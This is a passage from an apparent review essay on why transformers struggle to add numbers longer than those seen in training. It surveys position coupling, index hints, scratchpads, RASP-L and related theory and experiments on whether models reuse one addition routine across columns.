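The way a sum is written matters a lot even when the IDs are right, which suggests that alignment isn't the only obstacle. Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models with coupled IDs on several formats. The models were nearly perfect on long sums only if the numbers were padded with zeros and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. Padding without reversal gave some length generalization, but models trained without reversal were slightly less accurate even on sums of the trained lengths.

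Carries probably explain the effect of reversal, since a model that writes the leading digit first can't determine from alignment alone whether a carry will reach that digit. The case for a shared routine therefore requires that the model can find the two digits of a column and get the incoming carry from the column it has just finished. Zero-padding may help by removing the need for a separate rule for columns with only one digit, such as the hundreds column in 653 + 49.

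Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on numbers that were neither padded nor reversed, presumably because more layers can carry out the more complicated procedure this format requires. But padding and reversal made the six-layer models slightly worse. In a separate comparison with the padded format, models with one to five layers performed about equally well on long sums, while the median for six layers was a little lower.

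Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models learned a shortcut that works only for the lengths in training, but they did not look inside the models to check. The best six-layer runs were close to perfect up to 200 digits, so a model of this size can learn a rule that works at any of these lengths. Other runs used the same kind of sums and the same coupled IDs but did not learn such a rule as reliably. Correct alignment evidently makes it possible for a model to learn a length-independent rule but does not guarantee that it will.

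### What one layer cannot do without positions

Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model with no position encoding cannot learn to add. At the equals sign, each head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The weights depend on which tokens these are and not on their order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the average unchanged, and the model writes the same first digit. The original and shuffled inputs still contain the same tokens after that, so the model also writes the same second digit, and so on, even when the correct sums differ.

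For example, 653 + 049 and 650 + 349 contain the same eight tokens, including the equals sign. The first sum is 702 and the second is 999, but the model has to give the same answer to both. Cho and colleagues calculated that the best accuracy any such model could reach is 6.2% for three-digit numbers, 1% for four-digit numbers and 0.13% for five-digit numbers. Reversing the answer doesn't raise this limit.

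The proof applies only to one-layer decoders without position information. With two or more layers, a decoder can recover some information about order from the causal mask, so the ceiling no longer applies. The proof also doesn't cover one-layer models with ordinary absolute positions, although these trained poorly in the experiments. Cho and colleagues show by construction that one layer with two heads is enough when the position IDs are coupled. A one-layer model can therefore fit the digit routine, but without position information it can't select the right digits to add.

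### Sums of many numbers

Alignment is not enough for generalization if the number of operands varies. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained models to add between two and ten numbers of up to ten digits each. When all digits of equal significance shared a position ID, the models did well within this range but got almost nothing right outside it.

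The digit routine changes in this task because column totals grow with the number of operands. Including the carry, a column of ten digits adds up to at most 99, while one of 30 digits can reach 299. A model trained on ten operands has therefore never seen many of the totals it needs for 30. This explains why it fails with more operands, but not with longer operands. When the number of operands was fixed at three, one-layer models with coupled IDs trained on up to 40 digits generalized to 100 digits.

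Cho and colleagues solved the problem by having the model write out a running total after each number, a technique known as a scratchpad. To add 57, 48 and 96, it starts from 000 and writes 750, 501 and 102, which are the totals 57, 105 and 201 in reverse. Each step is now an ordinary sum of two numbers. Every token gets two IDs:

- The first ID gives the digit's significance, as in ordinary position coupling.
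- The second ID shows which numbers to add together. The operand 48 shares its second ID with the running total 57, because the next step is to add these two.

A six-layer model trained this way still had a median accuracy of at least 67.8% at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits each. A two-layer model with two heads per layer had a median of at least 90%. An answer counted as correct only if every running total was right, which for the largest sums means 1,023 correct tokens in a row. With the same scratchpad but either no position encoding or FIRE, models failed completely once sums reached 13 numbers of 13 digits each.

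Padding mattered less here than it did for one-layer models adding two numbers. Without zero padding, the models lost some accuracy but still did well with additional operands, and reasonably well with operands of fewer than 25 digits. The smallest model, with one layer and two heads, could add more numbers at once than it had in training, but not longer ones. Apart from that, the number of layers and heads had no consistent effect.

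Cho and colleagues also used a scratchpad and three IDs per token for multiplication. After training on factors of up to ten digits, their models multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. McLeish and colleagues had earlier used Abacus embeddings without a scratchpad, and their models multiplied almost perfectly within the training range of 15 digits but poorly beyond it. A middle digit of a product depends on more pairs of digits as the factors get longer, so the step that computes it again grows.

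Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a theory that fits these results. They prove that an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs under certain assumptions, of which two matter here:

1. Each output depends on a small number of earlier tokens, and this number does not grow with length.
2. Those tokens lie within a fixed distance of one another.

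Addition with a reversed answer meets the first condition, since each digit of the answer depends on at most five earlier tokens, as in 653 + 049. It fails the second because those tokens spread further apart as the operands get longer. Position coupling fixes this by giving the five tokens IDs that differ by at most one. A column of many operands fails the first condition until the scratchpad splits it into pairs. The theorem is about a simplified model and assumes that the irrelevant tokens are independent random noise, which is not true of the other digits in a sum with carries. It explains why aligned sums should be easier to extend, but it doesn't show what a trained transformer has learned.

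### Longer reaches since 2024

The learned model that adds the longest decimal numbers now appears to be one that is not a transformer. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that moves around a grid one cell at a time, reading and writing a symbol at each step. It learned from only 225 sums of numbers with at most three digits. For each sum, the training data included every move a hand-written addition program made and every symbol it wrote. The trained network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, where the graphics card ran out of memory. A sum of that size takes about 12 million steps.

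This network has no position IDs. It finds each digit by moving to it and applies the same small set of weights at every step, so reuse is part of its design. Papazov and colleagues also gave it as many internal dimensions as the adding program had states. Their result shows that gradient training can produce a routine that stays accurate over thousands of columns if the training data include the intermediate steps. It doesn't show which solution a transformer would learn, because this network had little room for separate copies of the routine.

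In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach with Mamba, a recurrent model whose memory has a fixed size. They gave it an external memory with movable pointers and trained it on worked examples of up to five digits. It then generalized to 1,000 digits. In both studies, the model moved a pointer one place at a time instead of having to find a distant digit, which is the change one would make if the alignment view is right.

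Among transformers, position coupling still appears to generalize to the longest numbers, at 500 digits, though it required training on numbers of up to 160 digits. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still lists binary addition as a task where ordinary transformers struggle with longer inputs unless they have index hints.

### The objection that the designer does the aligning

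Both methods give the model information that a person worked out in advance. Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*, calls this hand-crafted supervision and argues that performance collapses when the pattern of markers changes. Lee's model learns from the text alone how far to move its point of attention. With each step written out, it generalized from 10-digit to over 30-digit sums, a much smaller extension than Abacus embeddings or position coupling achieved. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) also attributes arithmetic failures to weak addressing, and its method adapts position information to the context instead of fixing the columns by hand.

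Golowich and colleagues point out that the software needs the ID of each answer token before the model writes it. This is easy in addition, where the IDs count down, but impossible in tasks where the next relevant position depends on the input. They changed the model so that it predicts the next ID along with the next token. This worked for inputs up to three times the training length on a task of following a chain of variable assignments, but they did not try it on addition.

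Cho and colleagues accept that their method needs a known structure. They say they aimed to build such a structure into a transformer, and they leave discovering hidden structure to future work. McLeish and colleagues claim that Abacus embeddings apply more broadly, because a program can find the numbers in any text and label their digits, and the embeddings work alongside the relative schemes that language models use. The same models also learned to subtract long numbers when half of their training examples were subtractions. But McLeish and colleagues did no experiments on ordinary language, so whether the embeddings would help a general-purpose model has not been tested.

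An experiment that tests whether adding is easy for a model that can already find the digits has to supply the alignment, so doing so is not a flaw. The objection to supplying it is stronger against the claim that ordinary transformers already have a shared routine but don't use it, because a model trained with coupled IDs may learn to add differently from one trained without them.

One result suggests that a transformer can extend its addition without any such labels. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer model with no position encoding on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. They then had it answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, added its answers to the training data without checking them, and repeated the process. The model eventually reached nearly perfect accuracy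 at 100 digits. This is not length generalization in the usual sense, because the model had by then trained on long sums, but it was never given the correct answers to those sums or told which digits belonged together. In each round, what it had learned from shorter sums let it answer sums one digit longer accurately enough for those answers to serve as training data.

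## The case that it depends on how easy a length-independent rule is to learn

Separate copies of the digit routine and one shared routine can fit the same short sums equally well, so which one the model learns depends on what training tends to find. On a third view, training tends to find whatever is simplest for a transformer. If a short rule works at every length and nothing simpler fits the training data, the model will probably learn that rule and apply it in every column. Otherwise it will learn something that works only at the trained lengths.

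Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, gave this view its best-known form. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer with fixed weights can compute the right next token at every length.
- A short program in a language called RASP-L can describe that computation.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

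### What RASP-L allows

RASP-L is a small programming language for computations that a transformer can carry out. Each line of a program needs at most one layer. A line either transforms every token separately or gathers information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as an attention head does. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues adapted it from an older language, RASP, by removing operations that transformers can represent but probably can't learn from examples.

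For addition, the most important restriction in RASP-L is on indices, the numbers that record token positions. A RASP-L program can check which of two indices is larger and step to the next or previous index, but it can't add two indices, halve one or use a calculated number as an index. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues argue that no natural set of position vectors supports such arithmetic at all lengths, so vectors that a model learns for 20-token inputs probably won't work for 50-token inputs.

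Ordinary column addition breaks these rules. Given 653 + 049, a program has to find the middle of the input, jump to the matching digits of both numbers and work from right to left in a loop. The jump is the hardest part to replace. A program could step back one token at a time, but longer numbers would need more steps, so no fixed program would work for every length. Searching for a digit by its value wouldn't work either, because the same digit may occur many times.

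Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found no RASP-L program for addition in this format, and their models did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. Untrained position vectors don't explain this failure. The models used learned absolute position vectors, and the researchers shifted the training examples around the input window so that every vector got some training.

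Copying shows the same problem without arithmetic. Models that learned to copy strings of up to 40 tokens, with no repeated tokens, copied strings of 50 perfectly. They can do this by searching the original string for the token they just wrote and copying the one after it, an operation performed by attention heads called induction heads. When the strings contained only two symbols, this search matched more than one position, and the models failed on longer strings.

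### How index hints supply a program

Index hints give each column a marker that a model can search for. With hints, Cho and colleagues write 653 + 49 = 702 as a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2. The letter b marks the hundreds in all three numbers, c marks the tens, and d marks the units. When the answer is reversed, the example becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = d2c0b7a0.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote a RASP-L program for this reversed format. Suppose the model has written d2c0b and now needs the hundreds digit. The program works it out as follows:

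1. For each digit of the second number, it looks at the hint in front, finds the first place where that hint occurs and adds the digit that follows it there. This gives the pair sums 0, 6, 9 and 12 for a, b, c and d.
2. The latest token is b, so the pair sum for the new column is 6.
3. The digit before that token is 0 and its hint is c, so the previous column had a pair sum of 9 and an output digit of 0, which means that it produced a carry.
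4. The new digit is therefore (6 + 1) mod 10 = 7.

The program also has to write the hints. It starts with the hint of the last digit before the equals sign, moves back one letter after each digit and stops after "a". Every lookup searches for a token and then steps to its neighbour, which is what induction heads do, and the program never calculates with an index.

None of these steps is specific to the hundreds column. A transformer that used the same heads and neurons to carry them out in every column would have a shared routine. But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present their conjecture as a prediction about behaviour, and they do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program.

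### When treating positions alike is simpler

The conjecture could explain why training might produce sharing even though nothing rewards it. For a transformer, a rule that treats all positions alike can be simpler than one that makes exceptions. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model reads 20 bits and must output 1 only if all are 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the model could have ignored them. Yet when the researchers put a 0 among those five bits, the model answered correctly every time. An attention head can search all earlier tokens for a 0 in one step, whereas ignoring the last five would take extra machinery.

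They suggest the same explanation for the experiment in which Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from one column of the training data. The simplest program treats all columns alike, so a model that learned it could handle a 5 in a column where it had never seen one. This fits the many sums the models got right, but not their errors, which were most common when the missing 5 was in the units column. A preference for simple programs may therefore encourage models to reuse the same addition circuit across columns, without being enough to make them do so fully.

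The explanation is also hard to test, because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. Failing to write a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and program length is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer, since one layer can sometimes do what takes several lines of code. Some of the conjecture's counterintuitive predictions have been correct, though. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the researchers had the model write out intermediate steps that seem natural to a person. Those steps need a longer program than the task itself, and the model performed worse when it wrote them out.

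### Carries and the variety of the training data

Hints also make a program possible when the model writes the answer in ordinary order, but the program is much longer because it has to find each carry in advance. It counts, from the left, how many pair sums so far are not 9. In the running example, the pair sums 0, 6, 9 and 12 get the counts 1, 2, 2 and 3. The 12 has a count of 3, so its carry ends up in the leftmost column with a count of 2, which is the hundreds. Columns with a pair sum of 9 don't raise the count, so the program can find the end of any carry chain without a loop.

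Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained six-layer models on both formats, with 20 runs for each setting, and tested them on 50-digit numbers. When the digits were random, models with hints generalized well in both orders. They then used sums with the longest possible carry chain, like 381 + 619 = 1000. They also tried training data with balanced carries, picking the length of the carry chain first so that long chains were as common as short ones.

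| Carries in the training data | Reversed answers, longest chains | Ordinary answers, longest chains |
|---|---|---|
| As they occur in random sums | Most runs perfect once trained on more than 40 digits | No length generalization |
| Balanced | Strong length generalization | Strong length generalization |

All four settings use the same hints, so alignment can't explain why one of them failed. The rarity of long carry chains in random sums can explain it. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of a carry chain through six such columns at any given place is one in a million. A model that uses only a few columns to the right will therefore get almost all random sums correct. Both changes help for the reason the conjecture gives, since reversed answers remove the need for this shortcut and balanced carries make it fail during training.

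### Hints with relative positions

The first models to use hints generalized only modestly beyond their training length, and they did worse with rotary encoding than with learned absolute positions. Zhou, Alon and colleagues' models generalized much further by combining hints, reversed numbers, FIRE and randomized positions.

FIRE is a relative position scheme that adjusts attention using a small learned function. Its input is the distance between two tokens divided by the current token's position in the text, with both on a logarithmic scale. This fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the sum is. Randomized positions replace the usual position IDs during training with random numbers in increasing order, drawn from a range larger than any test sum needs. Unlike a random offset, this leaves gaps between neighbouring IDs, so the model trains on large distances even in short sums.

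The models had six layers and about 25 million parameters, and they trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of sums right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the longest training length. For each training sum, the researchers picked a random stretch of consecutive hints from an ordered set of 102 symbols. Every column needs its own hint, so the models could not have gone much beyond 100 digits without more symbols.

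Without hints, models with FIRE, rotary encoding, no position encoding or another relative scheme called KerpleLog all failed on longer numbers. Those with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. The effects of the other ingredients depended more on how they were combined. Randomized positions greatly improved FIRE but made KerpleLog much worse. FIRE with ordinary digit order did about as well as rotary encoding with reversed digits, although its accuracy fell beyond 60 digits.

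The models' errors on 100-digit sums were spread fairly evenly over the columns, although some saved versions made errors at particular places. A model with routines only for the 40 columns of its training sums should have made most of its errors beyond the fortieth column. But a model with a separate copy of the addition routine for each hint symbol could still produce an even spread, because the hints were chosen at random and so every symbol appeared in short training sums.

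When Cho and colleagues compared hints with position coupling, models with hints generalized to shorter lengths than Zhou, Alon and colleagues had reported. The original code was not available, so Cho and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it with random-start absolute positions and with no position encoding. Their six-layer models generalized up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The two results are compatible because Cho and colleagues reported medians and did not use FIRE, while Zhou, Alon and colleagues reported their best run.

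Hints and position coupling both align the columns, but coupling leaves a simpler rule to learn. Hints double the length of the text, and the model also has to predict each hint in the answer and match it to the right digit. One-layer models can learn to add with position coupling, but with hints they could not learn even the training sums. A likely reason is that an induction head normally takes two layers, one to attach each hint to the digit after it and another to search for the hint. Position coupling puts the digit and its column into the same vector from the start, so one layer is enough.

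### Different outcomes from the same training data

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten of their models with FIRE on the same sums in the same order, varying only the initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. On 100-digit numbers, their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to about 0%. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training.

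The researchers then trained 15 models, using every combination of three sets of initial weights and five orderings of the data. The order of the data changed the results considerably even when the initial weights were the same, though the effect was much smaller for some initial weights than for others.

This spread is a problem for any explanation based only on the task. The ten models had the same hints, training sums and architecture, so the shortest program that fitted their data was also the same. The conjecture is only that such a model is likely to generalize, so it allows for exceptions, but it can't be used to predict which runs they will be. Accuracy on the trained lengths can't be used either, because it was perfect in every run. These models could evidently learn a length-independent rule, but how closely each came to learning it depended on chance.

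### A theorem that covers addition

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for transformers with learned absolute positions or no position encoding. They imagine an infinite series of transformers, each able to read longer inputs than the one before. At each step, an idealized learner chooses among the transformers that match the target function exactly on inputs up to half their maximum length. It picks one that is close to the simplest, under a penalty on layers, heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions.

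The theorem concerns functions that one idealized transformer can compute at every length while using position only to look at tokens within a fixed distance or to follow a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places. For these functions, from some point in the series on, every transformer is correct over its full length. The penalty leaves a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the training inputs eventually include that length.

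Addition of n-digit numbers is not one of these functions. Huang and colleagues prove this by splitting the input in half between two people. The first person sends a message to the second, who has to continue the computation. For any function in the class, a message of about C log N bits is enough, where N is the length of each half and C is a constant. Addition needs a longer message because, even if both people know the second number, the one who writes the answer could subtract it and recover the first number. The message must therefore contain all n of the first number's digits, so its length has to grow in proportion to n, which is faster than C log N grows.

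This means that the learner's chosen transformers must keep growing in some respect, such as their number of layers, the size of their weights or their precision. It doesn't prove that a transformer can never add numbers longer than those in its training data. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) concludes that if training favours simpler solutions, we should expect length generalization to fail on such tasks. The proof is about plain numbers, so it is consistent with the failures without hints and doesn't rule out the successes when hints are added.

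The theorem doesn't directly cover hints, because it assumes a fixed set of symbols and longer numbers need more hints. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a framework that may suit hints better. It extends C-RASP, a language for counting tokens that Huang and colleagues used to identify functions their theorem covers, and allows the vocabulary to grow with input length.

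We also can't use Huang and colleagues' theory to determine whether training produces a shared routine, because they largely assume one. In their theory, the learner can choose only among transformers whose internal algorithm is the same wherever the input starts, which is a stronger requirement than giving the same answers. This appears to exclude the imagined Model B, which has separate neurons for each position ID. Huang and colleagues consider the requirement natural for length generalization, but the first two views disagree about whether real training meets it.

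### Theory for simpler tasks

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first estimates, for idealized models with one or two layers. For any long input, the proofs construct a short one on which each model behaves almost the same way, so models that agree on all short inputs must nearly agree on long ones. The required length grows with the size of the weights, the number of symbols, the range over which the model uses position, and the desired accuracy. The experiments used counting, averaging over every p-th token, and predicting a token from earlier occurrences of the same context. The bounds give no training length for plain addition, since it lies outside the class of functions they cover.

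Other recent theory is about which solution a model learns when several fit the training data. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, two-layer transformers learned to shift a string by three places, training on strings of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, accuracy was 100% with rotary encoding but only 37% with learned absolute positions. The first 16 places make up a third of a 48-token string, so the absolute model's accuracy on the rest was little better than chance. A solution that works at every length exists for both encodings, but the transformers learned it only with rotary encoding. With absolute positions, the vectors for positions beyond the sixteenth got no training.

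Rotary encoding doesn't make a head reliable at every length, either. In the single-head version of the task, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, even though attention still peaked at the right distance. Attention was spread over more tokens, so the right one got a smaller share. A similar loss might contribute to errors on long sums, but the experiments didn't test arithmetic, which the researchers list as a next step.

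Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, test whether an attention pattern that works at one length still works at a longer one. They fit a single head that uses only positions to the pattern, extend it to a longer input without further training, and measure how often it still picks the right token. A rotary head scores 100% when the target is always the previous token, but zero when the task is to copy a string, where the distance to the target grows with the string. In 2,625 measurements on trained models, this score separated the combinations of task and encoding that generalized from those that didn't.

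Addition falls outside their main theorem because its answers depend on the tokens' content as well as their positions. The distinction between content and position still helps explain why hints work. In sums that aren't padded to a fixed width, the distances between related tokens grow with length, as they do in copying. Han and colleagues also found that a task based on induction heads generalized, although its score for position alone was zero, because the model could find the target by its content. Hints make this possible in addition too.

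Experiments by Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, test the claim that relative positions generalize. They kept the input at 256 tokens and varied only the distance between a ten-token passage and the place where the model had to copy it. The models trained on distances from 15 to 25. Outside that range, rotary encoding did worst and no position encoding did best. This is compatible with rotary encoding's success on the shift task, where the distance never changed. Rotary encoding lets a head use a familiar distance in a new place, but it doesn't help the head handle the new distances in longer sums.

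## Whether the position fixes create sharing or only train every position

Position coupling and Abacus embeddings both align the digits of a sum and use a random offset to train every position ID that a long sum will use. The alignment could help a model apply one digit routine in every column, but the offset could instead help it learn a separate copy of the routine for every ID, as the imagined Model B does.

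Short sums provide plenty of data for a model to learn a separate copy of the column rule for each position ID. In the main experiments by Cho and colleagues, the position IDs went up to 202 and the training set contained a million sums. When the training numbers had at most ten digits, an ID in the middle of the range fell on a digit column in about 37,000 of those sums, while the column rule has 200 cases (100 digit pairs, each with or without an incoming carry).

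Neither method can go beyond the highest ID used in training, a limit McLeish and colleagues acknowledge for Abacus embeddings. We would expect this limit whether the methods only train every position or also create a shared routine. A model with a shared routine still has attention heads that find digits by their position vectors, and an untrained vector could make them fetch the wrong digits even if the routine adds correctly.

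### Training every position is not enough

Training every ID does not seem to be enough. Cho and colleagues tested ordinary absolute positions with a random offset, which also trains every ID. They numbered all the tokens of a sum consecutively from a random start. The models generalized poorly to longer sums and were not clearly better than models with no position encoding.

The same thing happened on tasks that don't involve addition. Cho and colleagues trained models to copy or reverse strings of up to 40 digits. A one-layer model with coupled IDs was nearly perfect on strings of up to 300 digits, while six-layer models with random-start absolute positions failed on any strings longer than those in training. Copying doesn't require a routine for adding digits, so the six-layer models failed because they couldn't find the right digit. The failure on addition may have the same cause, in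 which case it isn't evidence about whether models learn separate copies of the addition routine for different positions.

The random offset trains every ID, but not every pair of IDs that a head has to connect. In this format, the model has to look back as far as 90 tokens to add two 30-digit numbers, and 180 tokens to add two 60-digit numbers. Two IDs 180 apart never occur together in training sums of up to 30 digits. With coupling, the IDs that a head has to connect are equal or differ by one, so short sums train every pair used in a long sum.

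Sabbaghi and colleagues prove a version of this for a simpler task, in which each output depends on the input at its own place and on the inputs on either side. Their model has one layer of simplified attention, and the weight between two places is the dot product of their position vectors. During training, only the first few places contain anything but zeros. The result depends on the position scheme:

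- With absolute positions, the vectors for the unused places shrink towards zero, so the model fails there.
- If the training examples are also shifted along the row, every place gets trained, but only together with places near it. Nothing corrects the weights between distant places, and these can become large. The proof for this case assumes that the neighbouring inputs have no influence.
- With relative positions, the model learns one weight for each distance, and the solution works at every place.

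In an experiment with 51 places, training used ten at a time. All three versions reached zero training loss, but only the one with relative positions generalized.

The addition model that Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on zero-shifted sums had a similar problem. It got 81% of sums right on ordinary numbers of up to ten digits. It got about 90% of units digits right, and at least 96% of the digits in every other place scored. Most columns therefore still worked when all ten were in use, but the model made too many mistakes to add whole numbers reliably.

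These results show that training every ID isn't sufficient, but Model B remains possible because its IDs are aligned and its neighbouring copies have been trained together.

### Why longer training sums extend the reach

With coupled IDs, how many digits a model can add depends on the lengths it was trained on, even when every ID has been trained. Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models with IDs up to 202 and counted a length as successful if median accuracy was above 95%. Models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the maximum the IDs allowed. In a separate experiment with IDs up to 1,003, training on up to 80 digits was not enough for 500-digit sums, but training on up to 160 was.

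The first three sets of models reached different lengths, which suggests that coverage of the IDs isn't all that matters. But this difference isn't evidence for a shared routine. A model that has fitted its training data can add short sums correctly at whichever IDs they are given, so if it has separate copies of the routine, they already work. In a 100-digit sum, the heads must select from many more tokens, which makes addressing harder whether the model has one shared routine or separate copies.

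Some of the increase could also come from the 95% threshold. Exact-match accuracy falls with length even at a constant error rate per digit, so training on longer sums could increase the length a model reaches just by making errors on individual digits rarer.

### One layer that adds 1,022-digit numbers

Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer, two-head transformer with coupled IDs can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the model's internal vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 37, the limit is 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 digits, and adding two entries to the vectors roughly doubles it. The proof gives the weights explicitly, so we can follow how the model works.

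Seventeen entries of each vector are for the digit and intermediate results. The others contain two binary codes, one for the token's own ID and one for the next ID up, with 1 and −1 as the two binary values. The dot product of two codes is highest when they are identical, which lets a head search for an exact match:

- The first head compares the current token's ID with the other tokens' next-ID codes. It therefore finds tokens whose ID is one lower, which are the two operand digits in the column the model is about to write.
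- The second head compares the tokens' own IDs. It finds the two operand digits in the column the model has just finished, along with the answer digit it wrote there.

Both heads also attend to a start-of-text marker, which counts as zero. Attention produces an average, so multiplying the first head's output by three and the second's by four turns the averages into sums.

Call the operand digits in the finished column a and b, and its answer digit c. If that column produced a carry, a + b − c is 9 or 10, and otherwise it is 0 or −1. The MLP takes the sum from the first head, adds a tenth of a + b − c, and then adds 0.21 as a safety margin. The last digit of the whole-number part is the next digit of the answer. For 653 + 049 = 2070, with the answer in reverse, the steps are:

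| Last token read | Sum for the next column | a + b − c for the finished column | Result | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0, as no column is finished | 12.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 10.21 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 7.11 | 7 |
| 7 | 0, as no digits are left | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0.11 | 0 |

The routine is fully shared across columns. The same weights compute the same function in every column because the heads only check whether IDs match, and the MLP doesn't use the IDs. Even the first and last columns need no special rule. Of the MLP's 82 neurons, 80 produce the digit and two detect the end of the answer.

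The construction also suggests why longer training sums might help. Attention always gives a little weight to the wrong tokens, and the total grows as the text gets longer. To keep the resulting error below 0.1, the proof multiplies the matching scores by at least ½ log N + 3, where N is the number of tokens. This minimum is about 4.8 for a ten-digit sum and 6.2 for a 200-digit sum. Training on short sums does less to push a model towards attention sharp enough for long ones. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether this limits their trained models, and the proof shows that a shared solution exists but not that training finds it.

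### What a trained model attends to

The two attention patterns that Cho and colleagues found in a trained model closely resemble those in the construction. They trained the model on numbers of up to five digits, with IDs up to 17, and averaged its attention over 10,000 sums of six-digit numbers. The patterns continued into the sixth column, although training with random offsets had already covered the IDs used there.

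Model B's heads could have the same attention pattern, fetching the corresponding digits in every column, but pass them to a different group of neurons for each column. The heatmaps don't include the MLP, so they can't show whether this happens. An average over 10,000 sums could also hide cases in which the heads attended to something else.

The inspected model had enough neurons for a separate copy of the column rule for each ID. Its MLP had 2,048 hidden neurons for 17 IDs, or about 120 per ID, while the construction needs only 80 to produce a digit. The model that added 500-digit numbers had the same number of neurons for 1,003 IDs, or about two per ID. Two neurons are very unlikely to be enough to recognise an ID and carry out the whole column rule, so this model probably did not have a separate group of neurons for every ID. It could still have used overlapping groups, with different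 combinations of neurons in different columns, but all the columns had to share its two attention heads.

### Methods that build the symmetry in

Models that add correctly in columns where they never saw a digit during training are better evidence for sharing. Sabbaghi and colleagues, for example, trained encoders with relative positions on numbers of up to five digits. Without a random offset, the sixth column and all those to its left contained only padding during training, yet the models still worked on much longer numbers. Their accuracy dropped abruptly only at 50 digits, where there was no padding left between the operands. Sabbaghi and colleagues think the models had come to rely on that padding.

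A separate copy of the addition circuit for the thirtieth column could not have learned to add from these data, so the models must have applied something they learned in the first five columns, which is called column transfer. Jelassi and colleagues' results with relative positions support the same conclusion. Relative positions encourage this reuse but don't strictly enforce it, since a model could still work out a column's place from its distance to the plus sign.

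Sabbaghi and colleagues also put up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the operands, and based the relative positions on the digits' significance instead of their distance in the text. The models generalized about as well as before.

Multiplying by a three-digit number required a different symmetry because each digit of the multiplier affects every column of the other number. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore gave each multiplier digit a position vector that stayed the same for every column. After training with the other number limited to five digits, the model kept 90% of its original accuracy when that number had 16 digits, whereas a model with only relative positions failed.

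Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, take the symmetry from a model's own attention. Their training numbers went up to about a million, so most had six digits and fewer than 5% had seven. An ordinary transformer learned these sums perfectly but got none right at ten digits. Its attention followed the right pattern up to the trained length and then broke down. Their method, attention bias calibration, extends the pattern in four steps:

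1. Train a model until it is nearly perfect on short sums, and average its attention scores over many of them.
2. Average the scores along each diagonal and vertical line of the attention grid. Because the answer is in reverse, the matching operand digit moves one place left each time the answer moves one place right, which makes a diagonal line.
3. Keep only the strongest lines, extend them to the size of the longer sums, and block attention everywhere else.
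4. Train another model on the same short sums with this pattern added to its attention.

The new model got 100% of 10-digit sums right, 99.9% of 20-digit sums and 99.8% of 60-digit sums. Training it took between a hundredth and a tenth as long as training the first model.

Lee objects that such fixed biases determine the extrapolation in advance. This fairly describes the addressing, since Duan and colleagues chose which directions to search and how strong a line had to be. But the biases contain no information about how to add two digits or handle a carry. The second model learned to do both from short sums and applied this in more than 50 further columns. The experiment is weaker evidence about the first model, because Duan and colleagues trained a new one instead of testing whether the original could add long numbers once its attention had been corrected.

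They also tried a simpler method, in which the position IDs restart from zero every T tokens. Each head could attend only to a limited window of tokens, and the researchers aligned the inputs in advance. This method reached 100% accuracy on sums of up to 60 digits. Because the IDs repeat, a model can tie at most T copies of the addition circuit to different IDs, so later columns have to share copies with earlier ones. The model could still rotate through several copies instead of using one for every column.

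### Tests that would tell sharing from copying

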